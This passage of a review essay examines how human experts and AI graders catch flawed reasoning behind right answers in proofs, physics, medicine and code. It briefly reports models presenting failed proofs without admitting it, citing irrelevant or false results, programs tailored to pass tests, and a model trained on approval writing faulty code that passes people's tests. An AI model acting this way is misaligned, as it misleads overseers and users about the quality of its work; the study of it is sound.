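However, Lean checks only the formal proof, and those 249 printed pages may still contain a gap that the formal version fills or avoids. A Lean certificate works like a reference answer for a referee of the printed proof. It establishes that the theorem is true, which could make the referee less inclined to look for flaws in the printed argument.

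The quantum-games result shows how natural this is. Henry Yuen, a specialist who had proved a weaker version in 2016, wrote the day after the release that he presumed the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he also wrote that he did not yet understand the proof. He said the write-up dwelt on standard material and introduced its crucial step without explanation, which would normally make him suspicious of a paper. His presumption about the theorem was reasonable, but he could not learn from the Lean version whether the printed explanation was sound or why the method worked.

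In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with Claude. Liu reports that the release consisted of a short explanatory note and a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines, with no conventional paper. No referee could read a proof of that length, but a mathematician can still read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that they express the Riemann hypothesis.

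## Olympiad contestants grading AI solutions

Competition problems are harder than school exercises, but a strong former contestant can judge solutions to them without being a specialist in the topic. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of expert verdicts, compared with about a hundred from the First Proof referees on research proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges to grade 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Each judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of a country's selection for it. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs.

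### How the judges worked

A judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and a proof with the model's name removed. The judge marked the proof correct or incorrect, gave a short reason, and could highlight faulty sentences. Judges could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

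The judges had written guidelines on how much to forgive. A proof passed if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in a competition, so it could contain a small arithmetic slip or skip a step that needed little work. It failed if it left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that the judge could not quickly find online. It also failed if it called a step trivial that was not immediately obvious. The models were instructed not to do this, so the judges had to assume that a model that did it could not prove the step. These rules settled in advance many of the disputes over missing steps that make other grading experiments hard to interpret.

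In one of the flawed proofs, DeepSeek-R1 had to show that a certain sum involving three positive numbers whose product is 1 is at least 2. It correctly showed that the sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the total of the three numbers' cube roots, and that S is at least 3. It then concluded that the sum is at least 2. This doesn't follow, because 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows. If S is 6, for example, the argument proves only that the sum is at least 1. The inequality is true, though, and a reader expects the proof to end with it.

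The solutions rarely included warnings about such problems. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and only 114 stated that the model could not solve the problem. Of those, o3 wrote 109. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a habit that was easier to catch, citing the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions. It often did this for problems unrelated to geometry, at points where it seemed to be stuck.

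### Right answers with failed proofs

In one part of the corpus, every solution has the right final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems from four competitions that ask only for a final answer, such as AIME, and asked the models for full proofs. If a solution's final answer was wrong, they had the model try again. The judges graded 438 of the solutions with right answers.

Three leading models of 2025, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about equally good at getting the right answer, but o3's proofs were notably worse. The paper compares the share of problems with a right answer to the share with both a right answer and a valid proof, and reports that o3 drops by almost 30% from the first to the second. It also reports that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This doesn't seem to be a share of its right answers, since 40.5% of them would then have had failed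 proofs.

The figures are most consistent if 59.5% is the second score, measured as a share of all problems. If the drop of almost 30% is a proportion, o3 got about 85% of the answers right, and 30% of those had failed proofs. If the drop is in percentage points, it got about 89% right, and 33% of those had failed proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop was 8%, so about 8% or 9% of its right answers had failed proofs. The two models would have seemed equally reliable to someone who checked only their final answers.

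Part of this gap may come from the models' writing style, since a terse model could fail under the guidelines for leaving out calculations it did correctly. The retries may also have raised every model's failure rate, because a right answer that takes several attempts is more likely to have been reached by luck. Failures were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry.

Even so, the judges were more lenient than the graduate students in Guo and colleagues' study, who rejected about half of the right answers. The true share of flawed proofs also depends on how many flaws the judges overlooked.

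### What 90.4% agreement shows

To measure reliability, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of the proofs. The judges agreed on 90.4% of these, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. The coordinator, an experienced judge, reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

The paper converts this agreement into an error rate for a single judge. Suppose every judge gives the wrong verdict with probability p, whatever the proof, and that judges make mistakes independently. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

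0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, so p is 0.051 or 0.949. The second value would mean judges are nearly always wrong, so the paper uses the first and estimates the error rate at 5%.

This calculation spreads the mistakes evenly over sound and flawed proofs, although the coordinator found that most of them were missed errors. Suppose instead that judges never reject a sound proof but miss each flawed one with probability m. They can then disagree only about flawed proofs, when one of them catches the flaw and the other misses it. This happens with probability 2m(1 − m), since either judge could be the one who misses it. The judges rejected about 57% of the proofs in the corpus, and if that is the share that are flawed,

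0.096 = 0.57 × 2m(1 − m)

which gives m = 0.093. On this account, a judge misses about 9% of flawed proofs, nearly twice the published error rate, although the data are the same.

Both calculations also assume that all flaws are equally easy to miss. If some are much harder to spot than others, both judges will often miss the same ones, and the data will count this as agreement. For example, take 500 double-graded proofs, roughly the number in the corpus. There are 48 disagreements, and each judge rejects 285 proofs (57%). If judges never reject a sound proof, all of these situations would produce exactly those numbers:

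| How hard the flaws are to catch | Flawed proofs | Missed by each judge | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All equally hard** | 311 | 26 (8%) | 2 |
| **237 that everyone catches, 96 that each judge catches half the time** | 333 | 48 (14%) | 24 |
| **253 that everyone catches, 128 that each judge catches a quarter of the time** | 381 | 96 (25%) | 72 |

In the second row, both judges catch 24 of the 96 harder flaws, both miss another 24, and they disagree about the remaining 48. The first row has a miss rate of 8% instead of 9% because it allows for flawed proofs that judges accepted, which the 57% leaves out. That 8% is the lowest miss rate that fits the numbers, unless some of the disagreements were false alarms. Researchers can't distinguish between the three rows by double grading alone. They would have to plant known errors in sound proofs or have a more reliable checker examine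 the proofs that both judges accepted.

The last two rows are probably closer to the truth than the first, because a reversed inequality sign is much easier to spot than a missing case in a long combinatorial argument. The two judges of a proof also had the same official solution and, for most of the project, the same AI-written list of possible errors. If that list left out a flaw, both judges were more likely to miss it.

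None of these miss rates is specific to solutions with right answers. The double-graded proofs came from the whole corpus, and only 438 of the 5,062 proofs belong to the part in which every final answer is right. Many of the other problems state a true result and ask for a proof, so their flawed solutions also have true conclusions. But some ask for an answer, and when the model got it wrong, a judge with the official solution can reject the proof without finding the faulty step. So the miss rate for solutions with right answers could be higher than the average.

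Missed flaws would lower the estimate of o3's failures. If judges missed 9% of the flawed solutions with right answers and marked no sound solutions as flawed, the true share of o3's right answers with flawed proofs would be 33% to 36%, not the estimated 30% to 33%. If they missed 25%, it would be 40% to 44%.

Dekoninck and colleagues also use the 90.4% as a human benchmark for AI judges. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ones 89.3% of the time, so it agreed with a human judge about as often as another human would. But agreement doesn't show how often either is right. If human verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, a perfect judge would match them only 95% of the time, and would appear to be wrong whenever it caught a flaw the human had missed.

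### Agreement about answers and about reasoning

Reviewers agree much more readily on whether an answer is right than on what is wrong with the reasoning. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, asked mathematicians to write research-level problems and grade AI solutions to them. To test the grading, they had several people independently grade solutions to 43 of the problems, which produced 144 pairs of verdicts:

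| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| **Whether the end result is correct** | 93.7% |
| **Whether the solution invents facts or sources** | 74.4% |
| **Whether it misunderstands a concept** | 74.0% |
| **Whether it contains a calculation error** | 70.4% |
| **Whether it contains incorrect logic** | 66.7% |

Two graders who each marked a random 40% of solutions as illogical would agree 52% of the time by chance, so 66.7% agreement is only a modest improvement. But two graders can notice the same bad step and both reject the solution, while one may call it a conceptual error and the other incorrect logic, so their disagreements don't mean that graders miss a third of the flaws. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges had an easier task, since they only had to agree on whether a proof passed.

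The graders in Schmitt and colleagues' study also scored each solution's overall progress from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 56.2% of the time and scores within one point 89.6% of the time. The 89.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random scores would be within one point 62.5% of the time if all four scores were equally common.

Some of the disagreements were false alarms, in which the second person to grade a solution rejected it for relying on a result they had never heard of, although the result existed and applied. The problem's author, who normally does the grading, is more likely to know the literature. But the same kind of step can also fool experts. Schmitt and colleagues found that models often go wrong in just one place, where they confidently cite a "well-known result" that makes the problem much easier. Several models sometimes took the same false shortcut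 independently, which can make the step seem right to a reader.

When teaching assistants disagreed about a grade, it was often because one of them had missed an error, as with the Olympiad judges. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) took 30 students' answers to a difficult five-part proof question in an undergraduate computer science course. One graduate and one undergraduate assistant graded each answer against a rubric. They agreed on the quality of the solution in 86.7% of cases and on the quality of the writing in 95.3%. They agreed on every solution to the second part of the question, but on only 70% of solutions to the fourth. Both graduate and undergraduate assistants missed errors.

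Verdicts on solution quality from an AI grader, o3-mini, matched the graduate assistants' 67.3% of the time and the undergraduate assistants' 62.7%. Mahinpei and colleagues found that o3-mini often identified real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did, and that it marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found a much larger gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons, though most of it came from the instructions. Native speakers of eleven languages checked 179 AI solutions to school mathematics problems. They agreed with an AI inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, 97.8% of the time on whether the answer was correct. If they thought the answer was wrong, they also had to say whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They agreed with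 the inspector on this question only 50.7% of the time, close to chance.

A second group of native speakers judged the same solutions and agreed with the first group 83.5% of the time, leaving out the cases they called unclear, which suggests that the question wasn't simply too vague. Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the people, including their narrower definition and their worked example. Its agreement with the second group rose to 82.1%, again leaving out unclear cases. A low agreement rate can therefore reflect differences in what reviewers were asked to look for, and a second human reviewer is needed to find out whether it does.

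Mistranslated problems in the same study show how a reference answer can affect judgements about reasoning. In the English version of one problem, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the answer is that 89% of all the puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots, so the answer that follows from the text is 11%. Most of the models' solutions in those languages arrived at 11% through reasoning, but the reference answer was 89%. Across 32 solutions to two problems with this defect, the AI inspector, with its original instructions, reported a dropped detail in 27. The two groups of human reviewers had the same reference answer but reported one in only 4 and 8. One reviewer explained that the model had not counted the man's puppies as spotted because the text didn't mention spots.

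Here a wrong reference answer made sound reasoning look bad, which is the reverse of flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer. Beesetty's reviewers judged the reasoning only when they thought the answer was wrong, so their agreement rates don't show how often people would agree about flaws behind right answers. They would probably agree less often, because a right answer gives no sign of a flaw.

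### Lists of possible errors

After the Olympiad judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them a summary of each proof and a list of up to four possible problems, both written by o4-mini. The researchers told the model to report anything suspicious, however small, and to leave the verdict to the judge. It had to flag every step described as trivial, even if it was. They also warned the model that if it found no problems, it had probably not looked closely enough.

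The judges said that the lists made them much faster and better at finding errors. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also found signs that an AI grader could catch details that human experts had overlooked in Olympiad proofs. But their grader sometimes missed major logical errors and was too harsh on correct solutions that used unusual methods. A list from such a model could include harmless details and omit the real flaw, and a judge who has dismissed several false suspicions may feel that the proof has been checked thoroughly.

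Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether the lists biased the judges. They had o4-mini give verdicts on proofs and compared how often the judges agreed with it before and after introducing the lists. They found no significant difference and concluded that the lists had not introduced bias. As a precaution, they still withheld the lists in experiments where an AI judge chose which proofs people would grade.

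That result is hard to reconcile with a large improvement in detection. If the lists had often helped judges find real errors that o4-mini had also caught, the judges should have rejected more of the proofs that o4-mini rejected, and agreement should have risen. The lists may have changed few verdicts and mainly saved time. Or they may have helped judges both catch some errors and recognize that some of o4-mini's other objections were mistaken, so that the two effects cancelled out. The judges also graded different proofs before and after the change, which could have hidden an effect.

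Nobody measured whether the judges caught more flaws with the lists, but the double grading made this easy to test. For each proof with two judges, the researchers could have given the list to one of them, chosen at random. If the lists helped, the judges with the list would have caught most of the errors that the other judges missed. The same comparison, restricted to solutions with right answers, would have shown whether the lists help when the answer doesn't reveal a flaw.

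## Physicists and physicians checking reasoning when the answer is known

The Olympiad judges usually had an official solution to compare with each proof. A reference answer helps graders reject wrong answers, but it may also make them read the steps less critically when the answer is right.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested whether AI graders can catch right answers reached through wrong reasoning. Physicists labelled many of the solutions first, so the study also provides some evidence about human graders. The other human evidence comes from medicine, where physicians have judged AI explanations knowing the correct diagnosis.

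### 237 solutions to 79 physics questions

Yeadon and colleagues took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, choosing ones that have one exact answer and take several steps to solve. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question, in numbered steps. The researchers inserted no errors, so the models made every mistake themselves.

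Each solution has one label for whether its final answer is right and another for its first false step, if there is one. A step is false if it makes an untrue claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier steps, even if the claim is later corrected or never used. Leaving out a derivation, or asserting something plausible without support, does not make a step false. This is almost the opposite of the Olympiad judges' rules, which forgave a small slip but not a large gap.

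Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two AI models labelled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 argued against them, and Claude replied. Claude then saw labels that GPT-5.5 had produced independently and gave a final verdict. The lead author combined the physicists' labels with the models' and resolved disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. The final labels showed 130 solutions with a right answer and no error, 24 with a right answer and an error, and 83 with a wrong answer. About 16% of the right answers therefore had a false step in the working.

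Yeadon and colleagues had first tried out the labelling in a pilot. Six annotators watched a training video, studied nine worked examples and independently judged 18 solutions. They agreed on answers much more often than on errors, as did the physicists and the AI models in the main study:

| Judgement | Agreement among six annotators (pilot) | Agreement between physicists and AI models (main study) |
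|---|---|---|
| **Whether the final answer is right** | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| **Whether the solution contains an error** | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| **Which step is the first false one** | 0.434 | 0.514 |

In the main study, choosing steps at random would have produced agreement of 0.151 on the first false step. If neighbouring steps count as a match, agreement in the pilot rises from 0.434 to 0.643, so some of the disagreement was about where a mistake began. The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then drops it. Under the final rules, a model that tries conservation of energy and then drops it has made an error only if it applied the principle incorrectly.

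The pilot annotators also rated how coherent each solution was. They gave the same rating 92.2% of the time, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question.

### The 24 flawed-but-correct solutions

The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning (67%), compared with 26 of the other 213 (12%). This suggests that careful readers find it hard to agree on such solutions, even when they know the subject. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a wrong answer almost certainly means there is an error to locate, while readers of a solution with a right answer can also disagree about whether there is an error at all.

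But 16 out of 24 doesn't measure how often experts miss flaws. The physicists' labels were compared with those of AI models, so in some disputes the physicist may have caught an error that the models missed, and others may have been about which step was false. Physicists also labelled only about three-quarters of the solutions. Yeadon and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 the physicists had flagged before the lead author settled the labels, so a human detection rate can't be calculated. Even that rate would probably be too high, because any errors that everyone missed are still among the 130 "sound" solutions.

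Yeadon and colleagues say they also had the reference answer when they made the labels, and the rules in the paper's appendix count a final answer as right if it matches that reference. They warn that having the answer could have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss, so the true number may be higher than 24.

Most of the errors they did find were harmless. In eight solutions, the model corrected the error or made it while trying an approach it later dropped. In seven, the error was in a side remark that the answer didn't depend on. In another seven, a slip in the calculation happened not to change the answer. In one of these, two errors cancelled, as in the notebook sum. The model included an extra factor, equal to either 1 or −1, in both halves of a product, and the two copies multiplied to 1.

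The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. One question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right. The other question asked, in part, whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the mute's extra mass does lower the frequency.

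These two solutions are about 1% of the 154 right answers, whereas the graduate students in Guo and colleagues' study rejected the reasoning behind half of the right answers they checked. The physics solutions came from newer models, but the difference is probably due as much to the definition of an error, which ignores gaps in reasoning. Under that definition, an expert who passed most of the 24 solutions might also have noticed the false step and decided that it didn't matter.

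### What a reference answer does to AI graders

Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check each solution for errors and identify where any error began. The models graded every solution both without a reference answer and with one, which the instructions described as known to be correct. The instructions also warned that a solution could reach the right answer and still contain a false step. In a third condition, the models received the answer only after giving a verdict.

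These are averages over the eight models. The detection rates are approximate, worked out from the study's other figures:

| | No reference answer | Reference answer from the start | Verdict first, then reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection rate, wrong answers** | 65% | 95% | 97% |
| **Detection rate, right answers with flawed reasoning** | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 34.5% | 24.3% | 29.5% |

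Having the reference answer from the start raised models' detection rate by 29.9 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. When the solution's answer was right, the detection rate fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% interval for the change from −19.6 to +3.0. So there is no evidence that the reference answer helped models find flaws behind right answers. It may have made them worse at this, but 24 solutions are too few to be sure.

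As with *ProcessBench*, this problem is easy to miss in an overall score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796 with the reference answer. But a program that only compared final answers would score 0.888 and still miss all 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

Giving the models the reference answer barely changed their balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers, from 0.586 to 0.597. It made them more lenient, so they raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer real errors. Believable conclusions made people more lenient in many of the syllogism experiments too.

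### Swapping the reference answer

As in the experiment with volunteers, the solutions with right answers may contain different kinds of error from those with wrong answers. To isolate the effect of the answer, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the reference answer. This improves on Sun and colleagues' test of answer confirmation, in which they changed the answer in the solution itself and so added a new mistake for the models to find.

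The researchers took 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the models that each wrong answer was correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no reference answer. In 177 cases, a model with no reference answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The model passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the matching false answer, but in only 2 when given the true answer.

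False reference answers also made models reject sound reasoning. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers supplied as the reference a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The models flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. In 83% of the new flags, the model marked a step in the middle of the solution as wrong instead of the final answer.

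Stronger models were just as vulnerable to false reference answers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when it had a false one that matched the solution's answer.

The models had some reason to trust the answer, since they were told it was correct and a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning. But answer keys can contain errors. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected these before the main experiment, but a grader using the original key could have passed a flawed solution because it reached the same wrong answer.

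### Giving a verdict before seeing the answer

In the third condition, each model received its earlier verdict and the true reference answer, and could revise that verdict. Of the solutions they had previously passed, the models now flagged an average of 94% of those with wrong answers, but only 18% of those with correct answers and flawed reasoning.

The models also withdrew some flags after seeing the answer. Models sometimes change a verdict just because someone asks them to reconsider, so Yeadon and colleagues subtracted the withdrawals that occurred in a control condition with no reference answer. Seeing the answer led the models to withdraw an additional 41% of their false alarms, but also an additional 19% of their correct flags on solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

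Committing to a verdict before seeing the answer did help the models locate errors. They named the first false step in 41.8% of all flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. Anyone using this method could also keep the first verdicts and check every flag a model later withdrew, since some of those flags were right.

Hiding later steps did not help. When the models judged one step at a time without seeing what followed, they located the first false step in only 19.6% of flawed solutions. This doesn't show that they needed to see the final answer, because the method hid the other later steps too.

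All these results are about AI models. No published study appears to have given human graders the same solution with different reference answers, or tested whether committing to a verdict first helps them find flawed reasoning behind right answers. People may be harder to mislead. When Beesetty's reviewers had a wrong reference answer for the problem about spotted puppies, they faulted sound reasoning much less often than the AI inspector did.

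### Physicians judging GPT-4V's explanations

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. They gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 169 (81.6%) correctly, but physicians found flaws in its explanations for 60 (35.5%) of those right answers.

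GPT-4V's responses had three parts: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning. Nine physicians each answered the questions in their own specialty, first from memory and then with outside sources. They then rated each part of GPT-4V's responses to those questions as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and explained any rating below correct.

The physicians had the journal's official answer and explanation while rating the responses. The explanation helps much more than the answer alone, because a physician can compare GPT-4V's description of an image with an expert account of the same case. This may be one reason they found so many errors in the image descriptions. Among the right answers, 27.2% had a flawed image description, 12.4% had flawed reasoning and 8.9% had flawed medical knowledge. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant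 syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

The rating rules may have hidden some flaws in the reasoning. They described incorrect reasoning as bad enough to lead to a wrong conclusion, so if the diagnosis was right, the worst rating a physician could give while following the rules literally was "partially correct".

Jin and colleagues had only one physician rate each response in their main analysis, but had the 34 internal medicine cases rated again to measure agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.470 for image descriptions, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning. Agreement on reasoning may have been highest because the rules tied that rating to the answer, which the physicians knew. *ClinicRealm* reports a wider range, from 0.26 to 0.79, among five clinicians who rated AI reasoning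 about hospital patients.

Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917 across the nine specialties. Jin and colleagues suggest that the two abilities may be related. If so, the weaker physicians probably missed some flaws, and the true figure is higher than 35.5%. But each physician judged different cases, and the better ones may simply have been stricter.

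GPT-4V is now obsolete, so the 35.5% is weak evidence about current models, but the same kind of error has persisted. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes models that chose the right answer but mentioned features that weren't in the image, or chose it without seeing the image at all. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) reports that misread images caused about 69% of the errors in steps critical to the diagnosis, though an AI judge labelled the errors.

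### Radiologists and wrong explanations

Jin and colleagues' physicians looked for flaws using the official explanation as a guide. A physician using AI at work has no such explanation and is mainly trying to reach a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the same quiz, with no maximum time limit and no list of options. Of the radiologists, 77 received advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats.

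The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the same as its first suggestion when it listed several:

| Format of the advice | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One diagnosis, little or no explanation** | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| **Five ranked diagnoses** | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
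| **Step-by-step explanation** | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were no less likely to accept a right diagnosis when the explanation was wrong. This group had 23 radiologists, and GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right. The percentages are consistent with radiologists accepting the right diagnosis in 167 of 184 judgements when the explanation was sound and 173 of 184 when it was wrong. That would mean eight cases of each kind, so half of GPT-4's right diagnoses in this format would have come with a wrong explanation.

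The experiment recorded only each radiologist's diagnosis. A radiologist who notices that GPT-4 has misdescribed a scan, but recognises the disease, should still give the right diagnosis, so the results can't distinguish this radiologist from one who never read the explanation. The 94.0% is therefore not the share of wrong explanations that radiologists missed.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. That may be true in comparison with the ranked list, which radiologists often followed when its first suggestion was wrong. But they followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with a step-by-step explanation (30.4%) and with little or no explanation (30.6%). The step-by-step format's advantage over little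 or no explanation seems to come from radiologists following right diagnoses more often, and from GPT-4 being right in 80% of cases instead of 75%.

A similar experiment could measure detection by also asking radiologists whether anything in the explanation was wrong. Each case would need two versions with the same correct diagnosis, one with a sound explanation and the other with a false explanation. Otherwise, the cases with false explanations might just be easier or harder to diagnose.

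### Forming an opinion first

Some evidence suggests that clinicians resist bad advice better when they form their own opinion first. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study of skin disease by Orson Xu and colleagues. Non-experts tended to trust both right and wrong AI explanations, but primary care clinicians were much less likely to be misled. Xu attributes this to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it. Users who saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis deferred to it more, so the researchers suggest asking users for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

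But expertise doesn't always protect clinicians from bad AI advice. In a trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, this group's reasoning scores were significantly lower than the other group's, although all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a similar problem at 16 Kenyan clinics, where 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final patient records.

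These studies tested whether clinicians follow wrong advice. Clinicians can sometimes catch wrong advice by comparing it with their own diagnosis, but that comparison can't reveal a faulty explanation for a right diagnosis.

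## Reviewing code that passes its tests

Programmers rarely have a reference answer for a whole program, but they have automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare each output with the expected one. A program can pass all its tests even if its logic is wrong, incomplete or tailored to those inputs. To find the fault, a reviewer has to read the code or try an input that the tests don't cover.

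### A prime test that stops at 5

Suppose a program has to decide whether a whole number greater than 1 is prime. It accepts 2, 3 and 5, rejects every other number divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and accepts everything else. This gives the right output for every number from 2 to 48, because a number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and below 49 that factor can only be 2, 3 or 5. The program wrongly accepts 49, which is 7 × 7.

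Up to 100, it makes only two more mistakes, at 77 and 91. Someone who tests it on ten different numbers chosen at random from 2 to 100 has about a 72% chance of missing all three mistakes.

This program uses a sound method but stops too early. Another program might use a false rule, such as calling n prime whenever 2ⁿ − 2 is a multiple of n. All primes have this property, but so do some other numbers. The first is 341 = 11 × 31, so the rule works for every number from 2 to 340. A third program might store the answers to the tests and return a guess for any other input. In one experiment, training on human approval led a model to write faulty programs that passed the tests people ran.

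A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, but a program has an output for every input. Faulty logic will usually produce a wrong output somewhere, even if the program is correct on every input that someone has checked. This gives code reviewers an advantage over referees of proofs, because they can investigate a doubt by running the program, while mathematicians can disagree indefinitely about whether a gap matters. For example, a reviewer who doubts a program that tests for primes can run it on 49, which is not prime.

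*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes PatchDiff, a tool that looks for such inputs automatically. It generates tests that expose differences in behaviour, and a person then decides whether each difference is an error.

### The maintainers' verdicts

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and an automated grader runs tests to check whether it solves the problem. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (people who help decide which changes go into their projects) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

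The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know who had written each patch, though they may have recognised some of the human ones. They accepted 68% of the human patches and, based on METR's averages, about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by treating 68% as a perfect score. Since 37 is about 54% of 68, nearly half of the test-passing patches still fall short. This adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad patches, and 68% of good ones, then the share g of AI patches that are good satisfies

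0.37 = 0.68g + 0.10(1 − g)

which gives g = 0.47, so slightly more than half are bad. The reviewers' missed flaws make the AI patches look better than they are.

The maintainers had to give a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't solve the problem, or its solution has bugs
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages another part of the project
- **Code quality:** the code is too long, ignores the project's conventions or has similar faults

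Only the first two reasons concern faulty behaviour. A poorly written patch may still produce the right output for every input, so the share of test-passing patches that behave wrongly is smaller than the share maintainers rejected. METR charts the reasons for each model but doesn't state the percentages. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

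The mix of faults also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Some of the code-quality verdicts are a matter of taste. Simon Ritter, an executive at the software company Azul, says in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good style depends on the maintainer's opinion. The results for human patches support this, since maintainers rejected 32% of them but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. By METR's figures, only a little over half of the test-passing AI patches reached that mark, so the gap isn't just due to maintainers insisting on finishing touches.

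The comparison with people is still unequal because the human authors could usually revise their patches after feedback, while the models had one attempt. The models were also released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR cautions that newer ones may do better. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing the test set because it had become contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions during training.

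METR's study shows that reviewers object to much of the code that passes its tests, but it doesn't give a detection rate. Nobody independently established which patches were faulty, so there is no way to count the faults the maintainers missed. Experiments with planted flaws can measure that rate.

### Faults that ordinary inputs don't reveal

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software professionals, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code had one of two security flaws, but both versions worked as long as users entered sensible values.

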